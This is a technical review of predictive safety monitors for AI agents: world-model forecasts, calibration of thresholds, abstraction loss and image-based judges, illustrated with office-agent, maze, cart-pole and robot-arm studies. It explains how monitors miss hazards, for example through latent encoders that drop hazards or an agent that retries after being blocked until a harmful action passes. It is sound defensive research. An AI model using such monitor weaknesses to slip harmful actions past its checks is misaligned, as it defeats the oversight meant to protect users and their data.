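# What level of abstraction a safety monitor should use when forecasting an agent's next state

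## What a monitor predicts before an action runs

A safety monitor inspects each action an AI agent proposes and allows, blocks or replaces it before it runs. The agent may be a robot arm, a car, or a language model operating office software. The simplest monitors check the current screen and the proposed click against a list of rules. A predictive monitor also uses a world model to forecast what would happen if the action ran in the current situation, then judges that forecast. The forecast can be a picture of the next screen, a vector of numbers inside a neural network, a list of named facts or a sentence. Each form contains only some information about the next state, so the choice of form determines which harms the monitor can catch.

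A monitor needs to predict because some harmful actions look fine when the agent proposes them. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a Python project running and changes the Python version of the whole machine to do it. The project then runs, but package managers and system services that relied on the old version break, and the repair can mean reinstalling the system. A rule check on the current screen would probably allow the change.

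Monitors that predict an action's result before it runs draw on several earlier ideas. The look-ahead comes from model predictive control, in which a controller simulates a short stretch of the future before every move. The veto comes from shields, which check a policy's actions against a formal model, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) places today's guardrails for language-model agents in that lineage. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) traces learned world models to Sutton (1991) and Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in whose work agents learn how their environment changes and simulate futures before acting. In about 2024, WebDreamer and WMA used language models to describe in words what a click on a web page would do, so that agents could choose better clicks. *SeerGuard* (2026), a monitor for phone agents, and SafePred apply the same method to safety.

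### The loop

Suppose a user has asked an office agent to send a folder of contract drafts to a colleague, and the agent is about to click "share link". The screen will then show only "link copied", but the folder's permission will change from "team only" to "anyone with the link".

In SafePred, the agent proposes one or more candidate actions. For each candidate, the world model (itself a language model) predicts the consequences from a compact description of the screen, the action, the task, the safety policies, the recent steps and the current plan. It then lists the policies those consequences would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. Candidates that score at or below a threshold count as safe, and the agent runs one of them. If none qualifies, the system adds the predicted risk to the agent's prompt, the agent revises its plan, and the process repeats, up to a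 set number of attempts.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish forecasts that only advise the agent from forecasts that gate its actions. Under advice, the agent uses its policy (π) to choose again, given what it sees (o), the candidate action (a) and the forecast (r). The new choice, a′ = π(o, a, r), may be the same action. Under a gate, a separate function G(r) either admits the action or sends it back for revision, and the revised action must pass G too. Only the gate is a monitor in the strict sense, because an agent that receives only advice can still publish the folder.

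Sending an action back for a second try works when the system can safely pause. A moving car keeps moving while a new action is chosen, so physical systems tend to use a safety filter instead. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor, a fallback policy that keeps the system within a safe set, and a scheme for overriding the proposed action with the fallback. For a car, the fallback might be braking. The filter's guarantee holds only if the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.

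For office software, the natural backup action is to do nothing or to hand the matter to a person. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) passes each refused tap of a phone agent to a second model, which asks the user to confirm, tells the agent to reconsider, or aborts. But doing nothing is not always safe. For example, a robot holding a pan of wax over a hotplate has to lift the pan.

### State, observation and abstraction

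The share-link case involves three things that are easy to confuse. The true state, x, is the complete state of the system, including the folder's permission. The observation, o, is what the agent receives, here the screen. The abstract state, z, is the simpler description the monitor uses. An abstraction maps each true state to such a description, and several true states may map to the same one. The world model, f, takes z and an action and returns the next z.

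The screen after the click looks the same whether the link is public or only the team can open it, so a monitor that forecasts o perfectly still cannot tell the two cases apart. Learned summaries carry a related risk. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and yet differ in a variable that affects which action is safe. Here, the colleague gets the link either way, so a model that has learned only to predict task success doesn't need to keep the permission.

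In real business software, an action can trigger further changes that the agent doesn't see. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment built on ServiceNow, a company IT platform, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows. In one case, an agent assigns equipment to an employee, and the tool reports success. Two workflows then make changes hidden from the agent. The first lowers the employee's clearance because they now have more than three items. This triggers the second, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has.

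Four leading models from late 2025 completed 2% to 8% of tasks without breaking a constraint when given only the tool's replies. With a log of every database change, they completed 14% to 30%. Those models are old now and their absolute scores matter little, but the gap comes from the information they were given, and a more capable model does not automatically close it.

### One click, four forecasts

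*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial on robot world models, divides the field into models that predict observations and models that predict states. An image forecast belongs to the first group. For the share-link click, it would show the same folder with a small "link copied" banner. Even if every pixel were correct, the image would not reveal the harm, because the harm never appears on the screen.

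A latent forecast is a vector, perhaps a few hundred numbers long, that a neural network has learned as a summary of observations. No one can read the permission directly from the vector, so the monitor needs a classifier trained on examples labeled "safe" and "unsafe". That classifier can only detect information that the vector contains. If the network learned only from screenshots, in which public and team-only links looked identical, the vector almost certainly doesn't encode the difference. If it also learned from permission records, the vector might encode the difference, but the only way to know is to test.

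The third kind, a structured state, consists of named variables. For a robot these are positions, velocities and contacts, or true-or-false facts such as "the cup is on the table". For the folder, the natural format is the audit entry of Gupta and colleagues, which lists the table, column, old value and new value. The forecast would be (folder_permissions, link_access, "team", "anyone"). A reader can see the harm in that one line, and a program can check it against a rule such as "link_access never becomes 'anyone' on a confidential folder".

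This works only if someone includes the right column and the world model predicts the change. In *World of Workflows*, the models scored below 30% at predicting audit entries, and one logged update in its appendix left 88 entries across four tables. There has been some progress since. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) reports that a world model built once by experimenting on the system predicted the effects of hidden rules more accurately than rereading the rules for every question did, mostly because it predicted fewer changes that never happened. But when a rule disappeared from the system, none of the three language models tested removed it from the world model.

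A forecast in natural language might read, "The link is copied, and anyone who obtains it can open the contract drafts." This makes the harm plain, but only if the language model knows what this button does in this product. The model might just as easily write, "The link is copied and ready to paste to the colleague", which is true but useless. Because sentences have no fixed fields, the model can mention a hazard that no engineer foresaw, but it can also omit one without leaving a visible gap. Checking the forecast also requires a reader, usually another language model, that recognises "anyone who obtains it" as a breach of "keep drafts inside the company".

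### Errors, horizon and yardsticks

A monitor makes a false acceptance when it lets a harmful action through, such as making a folder public, and a false refusal when it blocks a harmless one, such as sharing a folder that only the team can open. Ray defines the false acceptance rate as a share of harmful actions and the false refusal rate as a share of harmless ones. Separate rates matter because harmful actions are rare. If five clicks in a hundred are harmful, a monitor that approves everything is right 95% of the time while catching none of the harmful clicks.

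The horizon is the number of steps ahead that a monitor forecasts. In the share-link case, the permission changes at step one, but an outsider may read the drafts weeks later. A monitor can check a requirement on the permission with a horizon of one, whereas checking that no outsider reads the drafts would mean forecasting what strangers will do, which is infeasible. A good choice of variable can therefore shorten the horizon and make prediction easier. SafePred handles delayed harm differently. Its world model describes both the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, without simulating step by step, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable.

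Kinds of forecast can be compared on four measures, including fidelity and resource use. Fidelity is how closely the forecast matches what then happens, judged on the parts that decide the monitor's verdict. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity, since Zhao and colleagues found that some world models with fairly high accuracy still missed many of the risky cases. Resource use covers computing, time and access to data. In *World of Workflows*, for instance, GPT-5.1's cost per task rose from $0.14 to $0.41 when it received the database log.

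Failure modes are the characteristic ways a forecast misleads. Wang and colleagues list several: realistic images can conceal wrong physics, latent vectors can lose a hazard in compression, and models that track objects can miss a rare or hidden one. Checkability is how readily a person or a program can test the forecast against the safety requirement, and later against what happened. A program can easily tell whether a predicted database entry matches the log, but people can usually argue about whether a sentence matches what happened.

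### Setting the threshold

Many monitors compute a hazard score from the forecast and block any action that scores at or above a threshold. Conformal calibration is a way to choose that threshold from examples. Suppose a company has 99 examples of harmful actions that were not used in training, and it will tolerate a miss rate of 5%. It scores all 99 and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score.

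The threshold is the fifth-lowest score because this limits the chance of a miss to 5%. If a new harmful action resembles the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with theirs. The monitor misses it only if its score is among the lowest five. In general, with n harmful examples and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. This is the quantile rule from *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), reversed so that a high score means danger.

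With fewer than 19 harmful examples and a 5% target, k is zero and the monitor has to block everything. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrated a collision warning for drivers in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They proved a similar limit and found that about 30 dangerous examples are enough in practice for a 5% target. Ray had 35 violations and used half of them for calibration, which left fewer than 19, and at 5% all 23 language-model judges blocked everything.

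The guarantee is an average over all harmful cases, so a monitor could miss only 5% of them overall while missing most of the bad share links. It also doesn't limit how many harmless actions are blocked. If the hazard score were pure noise, the rule would still hold misses to 5% by blocking about 95% of all actions.

The kind of forecast a monitor uses can change how often it blocks safe actions, even when calibration makes the rate of missed failures equal. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty, and a monitor has to prevent spills. One monitor's world model had a camera, and the other's had a camera and a touch sensor. Kim and colleagues calibrated both on 50 spills, with a target of missing 12%. In fresh trials,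 each missed 14%. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only monitor allowed 18% of pours and the other allowed 60%.

The value of a guarantee depends on which rate it covers. CORA's method limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. If one proposal in two hundred is harmful, a monitor that blocks nothing meets a 1% limit.

All of this assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones, and that assumption fails in ordinary use. The text guardrail in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) raised no alerts on 192 harmless calibration replies. With new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. The monitor's own interventions can also cause the mismatch. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a robot controller with a threshold set for a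 10% alarm rate. The actual rate was 15.6% on ordinary runs and rose to 33.3% when the controller replanned after high scores, because replanning produced more of the situations that trigger the alarm. Both results concern false alarms, but the miss rate could drift in the same way.

An agent that tries again after being blocked is more likely to get a harmful action through. Ray proves that two systems can have the same error rates and behave the same way without a monitor, yet differ once a monitor starts blocking actions, because one stops after a refusal and the other proposes a new violation. If a monitor misses 5% of harmful proposals and the misses are independent, an agent that makes 20 such proposals gets at least one through 64% of the time. Ray's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted miss rate by the number of steps. Over 20 steps, a 5% limit becomes 0.25% per step, and by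 the rule above, the monitor then needs at least 399 held-out harmful actions before it can allow anything. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the division, but each example must then be a complete run of the agent.

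## What an abstraction may safely leave out

Calibration can hold a monitor's miss rate near a target with any kind of forecast, but how many harmless actions the monitor refuses depends on how it describes the state. Suppose an office agent proposes "share link" on two folders, and the monitor's description contains only the app, the button and the file type. Links to one folder open only for the team, while links to the other open for anyone. Both clicks get the same description, so even a better classifier would give them the same verdict and be wrong about one.

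### One description, one verdict

A fiber is the set of true states that share one description. If E maps each state x to its description, the fiber over z contains every x with E(x) = z. The two folders share a description, so they lie on the same fiber. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calls a fiber contaminated for an action if the action is harmful from one of its states and harmless from another. The folders' fiber is clean for "open", because opening either folder is harmless, but contaminated for "share link", because sharing only one of them is harmful.

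Information can be lost before or after the observation. The screen may never show the link setting, or it may show the setting but the encoder, the part of the model that turns observations into descriptions, drops it. Another encoder reading the same screen can recover the setting only if the screen shows it.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that covers every admission rule, so randomizing the verdict doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an action is safe in one state and harmful in another. The monitor admits the action in the harmful state with probability α and withholds it in the safe state with probability β. How different the two states look to the monitor is measured by δ, the largest gap between them in the probability of any event it could observe. Then α + β + δ ≥ 1.

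In the harmful state, the monitor admits the action with probability at most α. Its observations in the safe state differ by at most δ, so it admits the action there with probability at most α + δ. That probability is also at least 1 − β, which gives the bound β ≥ 1 − α − δ. For two folders that look identical, δ is 0, so a monitor that misses 5% of the harmful clicks must refuse at least 95% of the harmless ones. If δ is 0.3, it must still refuse at least 65%.

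Wan and colleagues trace the qualitative version of this result to work on supervisory control from 1988, and they point out that safe operation is still possible. A company could switch off public links so the dangerous state never arises. The monitor could allow only actions that are safe in both states, such as emailing the drafts to the colleague, or it could hand control to a backup policy. It could also gather more information. If it can open the sharing dialog and read the setting, δ rises to 1 and the conflict disappears.

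Whether an omission matters depends on the rule the monitor enforces. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies security monitors that record which events have occurred but not their order. Such a monitor can enforce a "Chinese Wall" policy, which stops a consultant who has opened one bank's files from opening a rival bank's. That policy depends only on which files have already been opened. But the monitor cannot enforce a policy that permits only the sequences a-b-c-d and b-a-d-c, because its record is the same after a-b as after b-a. It has to permit c next to allow the first sequence and d next to allow the second, so it also permits the forbidden sequence a-b-d-c.

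If a monitor can only allow or block, a designer can check whether states can safely share a description by comparing them two at a time. Comparing pairs is not enough when the monitor can also ask the user, as many office monitors can. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) constructs three states in which every pair shares a best response but the three together do not. For example, "allow" or "ask" might be acceptable for an urgent and legitimate share, "ask" or "block" for a confidential folder, and "allow" or "block" for an unattended overnight job, which would stall on a question. If all three have the same description, any fixed response is wrong for one of them.

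Li and Shen prove that with m possible responses, no minimal conflict involves more than m states, so a designer with three responses has to check only groups of up to three states. It is unclear how often such conflicts occur in practice. Li and Shen produced one in a controlled example, but the one they found by searching natural-language cases did not replicate.

### Counting the refusals

Suppose a log contains 100 safe "share link" clicks and 2 harmful ones. A coarse description distinguishes clicks that shared a folder from clicks that shared a single document. Both harmful clicks shared folders, as did 40 of the safe ones. A second description also records the link permission.

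| Description | Group | Safe clicks | Harmful clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Documents | 60 | 0 |
| Coarse | Folders | 40 | 2 |
| With permission field | Documents | 60 | 0 |
| With permission field | Folders, team only | 38 | 0 |
| With permission field | Folders, anyone | 2 | 2 |

With the coarse description, a monitor has to block the whole folder group to catch both harmful clicks, so it also blocks 40 safe ones. With the permission field, it can catch both by blocking only the last group, which includes 2 safe clicks. Those two safe clicks might involve a press kit and a price list, which the company wants the public to see. Adding a confidentiality field would separate them from the drafts.

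A description can have too many fields, because the count is informative only when the groups are broad enough to include future actions. If the description included the exact time of each click, every click would have its own group. The monitor could then refuse exactly the two harmful clicks, but the next click would fall into a new group, for which the log contains no evidence.

### An exact model and an unseen danger

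A folder's permission stays the same until someone changes it. In a physical system, the part of the state that the description leaves out can keep moving, and this allows a more serious failure. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, demonstrate it with two variables. With a dot for the rate of change and a for the action, the system is

ẋ₁ = a + c·x₂

ẋ₂ = b·x₁ − s·x₂

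The encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁. True safety is h = (1 − x₁) − ℓ·x₂, where ℓ is a positive constant, and the system is safe while h is zero or more. If c is 0 and s is negative, the hidden variable x₂ grows by itself but never affects x₁, and the model "z changes at the rate a" is always exactly right.

Suppose s = −1, ℓ = 0.5, x₁ starts at 0, and the action stays at zero. If x₂ starts at 0, it stays there and h remains 1. If x₂ starts at 0.1, it grows as 0.1·eᵗ, so h = 1 − 0.05·eᵗ. The system becomes unsafe at about t = 3, when h falls below zero, and by t = 5, h is about −6.4. In both runs, z is 0 throughout.

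A certificate is a function φ of the description that never exceeds true safety, so φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every state x the system can reach. If φ is positive, the true state is safe. No such function exists here, because φ(0) would have to be at most h(x) for every reachable state with z = 0, and h(x) falls without limit across those states.

The example combines three conditions that together rule out every certificate. The hidden variable is unobservable from the description, it is unstable, and safety has no lower limit along the reachable part of the fiber. Without any one of them, the problem becomes manageable:

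- If c is not zero, the hidden variable affects how z moves, and a monitor can compute it as x₂ = (ż − a)/c. With c at 0.01, however, this multiplies any error in measuring ż by a hundred.
- If s is positive and x₁ stays bounded, x₂ stays within a band, so h can fall only so far.
- If h depends on tanh(x₂), which never exceeds 1, instead of x₂, then 1 − z − ℓ is a valid certificate even though the hidden variable still grows unseen.

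Many runtime checks compare each forecast with what happens next and raise an alarm when the two differ. This comparison fails here because z moves exactly as predicted, so the prediction error is zero in both the safe run and the unsafe one. Mootz and colleagues extend the point to every monitor that uses only past and present values of z and a. Both runs produce the same history of these values, so a longer memory or a new threshold can't distinguish them, and the encoder has to keep more information.

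The paper also gives a more physical example, a simulated pole balancing on a cart whose track extends 2 metres to each side. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity and discards the cart's position and speed. This loses no accuracy, because the discarded variables don't affect the pole in this frictionless model. In two runs, the pole started at the same tilt, but the cart started in different places and at different speeds. The two latent histories were identical, but one cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

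The paper gives an almost complete test for linear systems. A certificate can carry over if true safety doesn't depend on any hidden part of the state that grows, provided that the visible part stays bounded and no hidden part sits exactly on the border between growing and decaying. If safety does depend on a growing hidden part, no continuous certificate exists outside degenerate cases. A designer can check this from the system's equations before training a policy or a monitor.

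### The two margins

When the part of the state that a description leaves out stays bounded, a certificate on the description still limits how unsafe the true state can become, though two margins loosen that limit. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived the margin for world-model errors in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. Their method uses a barrier function φ(z) of the description z. The controller keeps φ from dropping below zero by limiting how fast it may fall as it nears zero. Suppose the model mispredicts the motion of z by at most γ, φ changes by at most L per unit of z, and the controller lets φ fall no faster than λ·φ. Then φ can fall no lower than −σ on the true system, where σ = Lγ/λ.

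That margin protects φ, which has a single value on each fiber, but true safety can vary along the fiber. Mootz and colleagues measure this variation with the fiber defect. They choose a reference state x_z on each fiber and define the defect D(z) as the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over the reachable states x on that fiber. This is how far true safety can drop below the reference while the description stays the same. If safety is constant along the fiber, D is zero and the omission does no harm. In the system with no certificate, D is infinite.

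Let D̄ be the worst defect on any reachable fiber. If φ(z) never exceeds the true safety of the reference state, and the system starts with φ at −σ or above, then at all times

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(σ + D̄)

The right-hand side is zero or negative, so this bound only limits how unsafe the system can become. To guarantee safety, the designer must build both margins into the barrier and check again that the controller can satisfy the stricter version.

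The two-variable system shows how the defect grows while the monitor's reading stays put. Mootz and colleagues set b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, with zero action and x₁ fixed at 0.5, and let x₂ start anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8. The model is exact, so σ is zero, and the barrier φ = 1 − z stays at 0.5. Only s varies, which sets how strongly the hidden variable decays. Their formula for the defect gives these values:

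| Decay s | Upper limit of hidden x₂ | Barrier φ | Fiber defect D | Worst true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | none | 0.5 | infinite | no lower limit |

### Overlap, measured in a maze

Engineers need the true state and a numerical safety function to compute a fiber defect, but a log usually records only whether each action ended well. With a yes-or-no label, the worst defect equals one as soon as a single fiber is contaminated, so engineers can't use it to rank encoders. Learned vectors are also almost never exactly the same at two logged moments, so the log almost never shows two states on one fiber.

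Mootz, Amani and Akhavian solve both problems by grouping similar vectors and similar actions into cells. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe logged actions whose cell also contains a harmful one. In the "share link" log, the overlap is 0.40 with the coarse description and 0.02 with the permission field.

If a monitor gives one verdict per cell and accepts no logged harmful action, it must refuse at least a certain share of the logged safe actions, called the overlap. Suppose cell j contains a_j safe and b_j harmful actions. To accept no harmful action, the monitor must refuse every cell in which b_j is at least 1, including the safe actions in those cells. The overlap is the number of those safe actions divided by the number of safe actions in the log. A monitor that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

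The test environment is PointMaze, a simulation in which a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. Each episode has a block at a random place, visible in the camera image but absent from the readings of the ball's position and velocity. The monitor checks five pushes at a time and brakes if it refuses them. An action counts as harmful if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that would follow. The data are 3,000 episodes of random pushes, in which about 17% of actions were harmful.

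The experiment compares three encoders that receive the same images and readings. The planner's encoder belongs to a world model trained without safety labels. The joint encoder has the same design but is also trained to predict the safety label. The safety encoder is a smaller network trained only on safety labels. The researchers trained the same small classifier on each encoder's output and used conformal calibration to set each classifier's threshold for a 2% miss rate. For reference, they also ran the same classifier on the full simulator state, including the block's position.

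| Monitor's input | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 0.96–0.97 | 0.302 | 0.153 | 0.39 |
| Joint latent | 0.94–0.96 | 0.318 | 0.116 | 0.32 |
| Safety latent | 0.44–0.46 | 0.161 | 0.029 | 0.72 |
| Full state | not measured | 0.259 | not reported | 0.74 |

The refusal rates are far below the overlaps because a trained classifier can give different verdicts within a cell, and the overlap is the minimum refusal rate only for monitors that give one verdict per cell. The exact overlaps also depend on cell size. With twice as many latent cells, the safety latent's overlap fell to 0.37 and the other two fell to roughly 0.8, so the gap between them was still large.

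All three latent monitors missed about 2% of harmful actions overall, the rate they were calibrated for, but the monitor on the planner's latent missed 15% of the hazards that the block caused. To find out why, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was harmful in one and safe in the other. The planner's latent was almost identical within each pair, because the planner's encoder had dropped the block even though the images showed it. Its monitor therefore gave both pushes the same verdict in every pair, refusing both in 484 and accepting both in 116. The monitor on the safety latent gave the right verdicts in 86% of pairs.

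With no monitor, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball against a wall and 11% with it against the block. The safety-latent monitor kept the goal rate at 72% and cut those contacts to 6% and 1%. The other two latent monitors had even fewer wall contacts, but they mostly stopped the ball before it made much progress. In these runs, the safety-latent monitor used a different classifier, trained together with its encoder. That classifier had done slightly worse on the logged data, rejecting 19% of safe actions instead of 16%.

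The full state determines whether a push is harmful, so no safe case shares a full state with a harmful one. Yet the classifier that used the full state refused 26% of safe actions, against 16% with the safety latent. Li and Shen split a controller's excess loss into three parts: information missing from its input, limits on the rules it can express, and error in fitting those rules. With the full state, no information is missing, so the extra refusals must come from limits on the rules the small classifier can express or from error in fitting them. The safety encoder had probably already arranged the information so that a small network could use it.

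Another reference run supports this. The same classifier refused 56% of safe actions when given only the ball's position and velocity, compared with 30% when given the planner's latent, even though neither input included the block's position.

A better classifier cannot recover missing information, and Li and Shen measured the loss from missing information separately in language models. A controller used the policy text and two on/off features from inside SmolLM2, a small model, to choose whether the model should help, ask for clarification or refuse. One request, for an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, had the same policy and feature values as a request for fabricated documents, so the controller had to treat them alike. The best shared response, refusing both, gives an average loss of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 if each request could get its own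 response. Li and Shen picked this pair to illustrate the problem, but across 96 test states the loss from missing information was still about 0.11, even for the best possible rule.

The maze results come from one environment and one world model, with one training run each for the planner's encoder and the joint encoder. The calibration covers the random pushes in the log, not those a planner selects. The ranking might change in other settings. The argument about states that share a description does not depend on the experiment.

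### Enough for the task, enough for safety

The planner's encoder received an image of the block but discarded it, probably because of its training objective. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) developed the world model used in the maze in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. The standard objective for such models is to predict the next latent vector while keeping the vectors from all becoming alike. They prove that this objective can reach its minimum even if the encoder discards every unstable part of the system.

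Low prediction error is no evidence that an encoder has kept what a monitor needs. The state can be split into a part that grows and a part that settles, with the encoder keeping only the part that settles. That part's next value depends only on its current value and the action, so prediction is perfect. It also varies enough from case to case to satisfy the safeguard against identical vectors.

Toso and colleagues add a second objective that requires the model to reconstruct the actions in a short sequence from its first and last latent vectors. For linear systems, they prove that perfect reconstruction preserves every direction in which actions can move the state within that sequence. The maze's world model also used this objective, but no push can move the block, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the model preserves the block's position.

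A description is sufficient for a task if an agent can choose its best action from it. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which states share a description whenever the same action is best in each. This is the smallest description that preserves the agent's performance. A description is sufficient for safety if no reachable fiber is contaminated for any action the agent might propose.

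Even if the task's reward includes a penalty for harm, an abstraction based on best actions can leave out details the monitor needs. Suppose the best way to send the drafts is by email, whatever the folder's permission. The abstraction will then merge the public folder with the team-only one, because emailing is best for both. But the monitor has to judge the action the agent actually proposes, and if that is "share link", the two folders need different verdicts.

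A description sufficient for safety can be much smaller than one sufficient for the task. The monitor doesn't need to know what the drafts say or why the colleague wants them. In the maze, the safety latent had 20 numbers and the planner's latent had 192. Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent state should be judged by whether it keeps what its role requires, not by how much it keeps. Sharing one latent between the two roles worked poorly in the maze, where adding safety labels to the world model's training barely reduced the overlap.

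The cart and pole allow a cleaner comparison because the two kinds of sufficiency can be measured side by side. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues trained 30 pairs of encoders to compress the system's four state variables into two numbers. One encoder in each pair learned to predict the motion and imitate an expert controller. The other also had to keep the cart's position recoverable from the two numbers. On held-out runs, both kinds imitated the expert equally well, up to the noise in the expert's own actions.

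Encoders that kept the cart's position did much better on safety than plain encoders. Their typical error in recovering the position was 0.6 centimetres, compared with 14 for the plain encoders, and their median estimated fiber defect was 0.03, compared with 0.80. Model error did not reflect this advantage and was, if anything, slightly larger for the position-keeping encoders. After both margins were subtracted, the estimated transfer bound left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 position-keeping encoders and for none of the 29 plain encoders that had stayed on the track.

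These are estimates from sampled runs, made with access to the true state, and Mootz and colleagues don't present them as certificates. A large defect also doesn't mean that the controller will crash, since 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in every test run. The exception was a plain encoder, and its barrier value was still 0.26, which counts as safe, when the cart reached the edge.

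## Predicting images

An encoder can discard the one variable a monitor needs, as the planner's encoder did with the block in the maze. Forecasting the whole camera image seems to avoid that risk, because an image keeps everything the camera can see. But the monitor then depends on a model that can predict future images accurately and a judge that can interpret them.

### From noise to a verdict

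Most current video world models are diffusion models. In training, the model receives a real clip of the future, x, mixed with random noise, ε, and learns to predict the noise. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, write the mixture at noise level τ as

x(τ) = α(τ)·x + σ(τ)·ε

As τ rises, α falls and σ grows, until only noise is left. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. It also receives the recent camera images and the proposed actions at every step, so the finished clip should show what those actions lead to. In this scheme all the randomness comes from the starting noise, so the same scene and action can produce different futures when the starting noise differs. For example, when a robot drops an open bag from a height, the contents may spill in one clip but not in another.

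The simplest judge is a classifier trained on images labeled "safe" and "unsafe". A vision-language model, which reads images and text together, can judge clips without a fixed list of hazards. Seo and colleagues give the model a sentence such as "the coffee beans spill" and ask it whether the sentence describes the clip, yes or no. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no), so a clip scores about 1.4 if the model assigns 80% probability to "yes" and 20% to "no". People can also judge the clips, as they did for Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025).

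When a visual judge finds no faults, that is fairly weak evidence of safety. *RoboGaze* (2026) uses vision-language models to find faults in generated robot videos, and an empty report means only that no failure is visible in the sampled frames. The paper's list of faults does not include safety.

### The case for images

An image forecast doesn't require anyone to choose the state variables in advance. An engineer describing a robot's workspace would probably include the distance from the gripper to the table, but might not think of a mug slowly slipping out of the gripper. An accurate predicted video of the next second would show both.

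*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that predicting images helps a monitor. Its robot runs on a world-action model, a network that generates both movements and video of their results. The model proposes a chunk of 16 commands, then holds them fixed and generates a low-resolution picture of the outcome for each camera. A small separate network, the guard, reads the current views, the robot's joint state, the commands and the generated pictures. It gives a risk score to each command and one to the whole chunk, and takes the highest. If that score reaches a threshold, the robot backs off a short way and the model proposes another chunk.

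The guard learned from about 25,000 short stretches of robot motion. Most came from simulators, where the researchers disturbed good demonstrations, ran the result and recorded what physically happened. They then compared several monitors over 400 simulated trials, each set to reject the same share of chunks:

| Monitor | Trials with a hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Guard without generated pictures | 16.8% |
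| Monitor using predicted latent vectors | 15.3% |
| Guard with pictures of the proposed commands' outcome | 10.8% |

In a separate validation test, the pictures raised the guard's accuracy by 7.9 points on drops and slips but only 2.6 on collisions. This makes sense because a collision can often be predicted from the commanded position, while a slip shows only in the outcome. By contrast, a conventional collision checker with the exact geometry cut trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11, but drops and slips only from 56 to 49. The guard cut drops and slips to 25.

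On a real robot arm, the guard with predicted images reduced hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 staged runs. Without the images, it reduced them to 13, so most of the benefit came from a trained judge that receives the scene and the commands. Adding the images removed about half of the remaining hazards. On four tasks absent from the guard's training, hazards fell less, from 29.8% to 17.3% of trials.

The second advantage is that existing visual models can serve as judges, although they seem to need training first. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same hazard data and given the generated pictures, reached 91.1% balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hazards caught and safe actions accepted) on a 300-question test, compared with 94.2% for the guard. The best of ten general-purpose models without that training, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 73.0%. But these ten models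 did not receive the generated pictures, so this is not a fair test of how well they would judge a forecast.

People can also inspect images. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had two experts label failures in real and generated robot videos by type and stage, and the experts agreed on 92% before resolving their disagreements. Nobody could label a list of latent numbers this way. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm in an image. Shan and colleagues had to define unwanted contact, loss of support and a knife too close to a hand before they could train their guard.

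### Forecasting against direct classification

A monitor can skip the forecast and train a network to go straight from recent images to "safe" or "unsafe". Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, compared the two approaches on three systems steered from camera images:

- a simulated racing car, which is safe while it stays on the track
- a simulated cart balancing a pole, which is safe while the pole leans no more than 6 degrees
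- a small physical "donkey car", which is safe while it stays in the right-hand lane

The predictor uses recent images and actions to forecast whether the system will be safe k frames later. It predicts where the existing controller will take the system and does not compare alternative actions, so the task differs slightly from vetting a proposed action.

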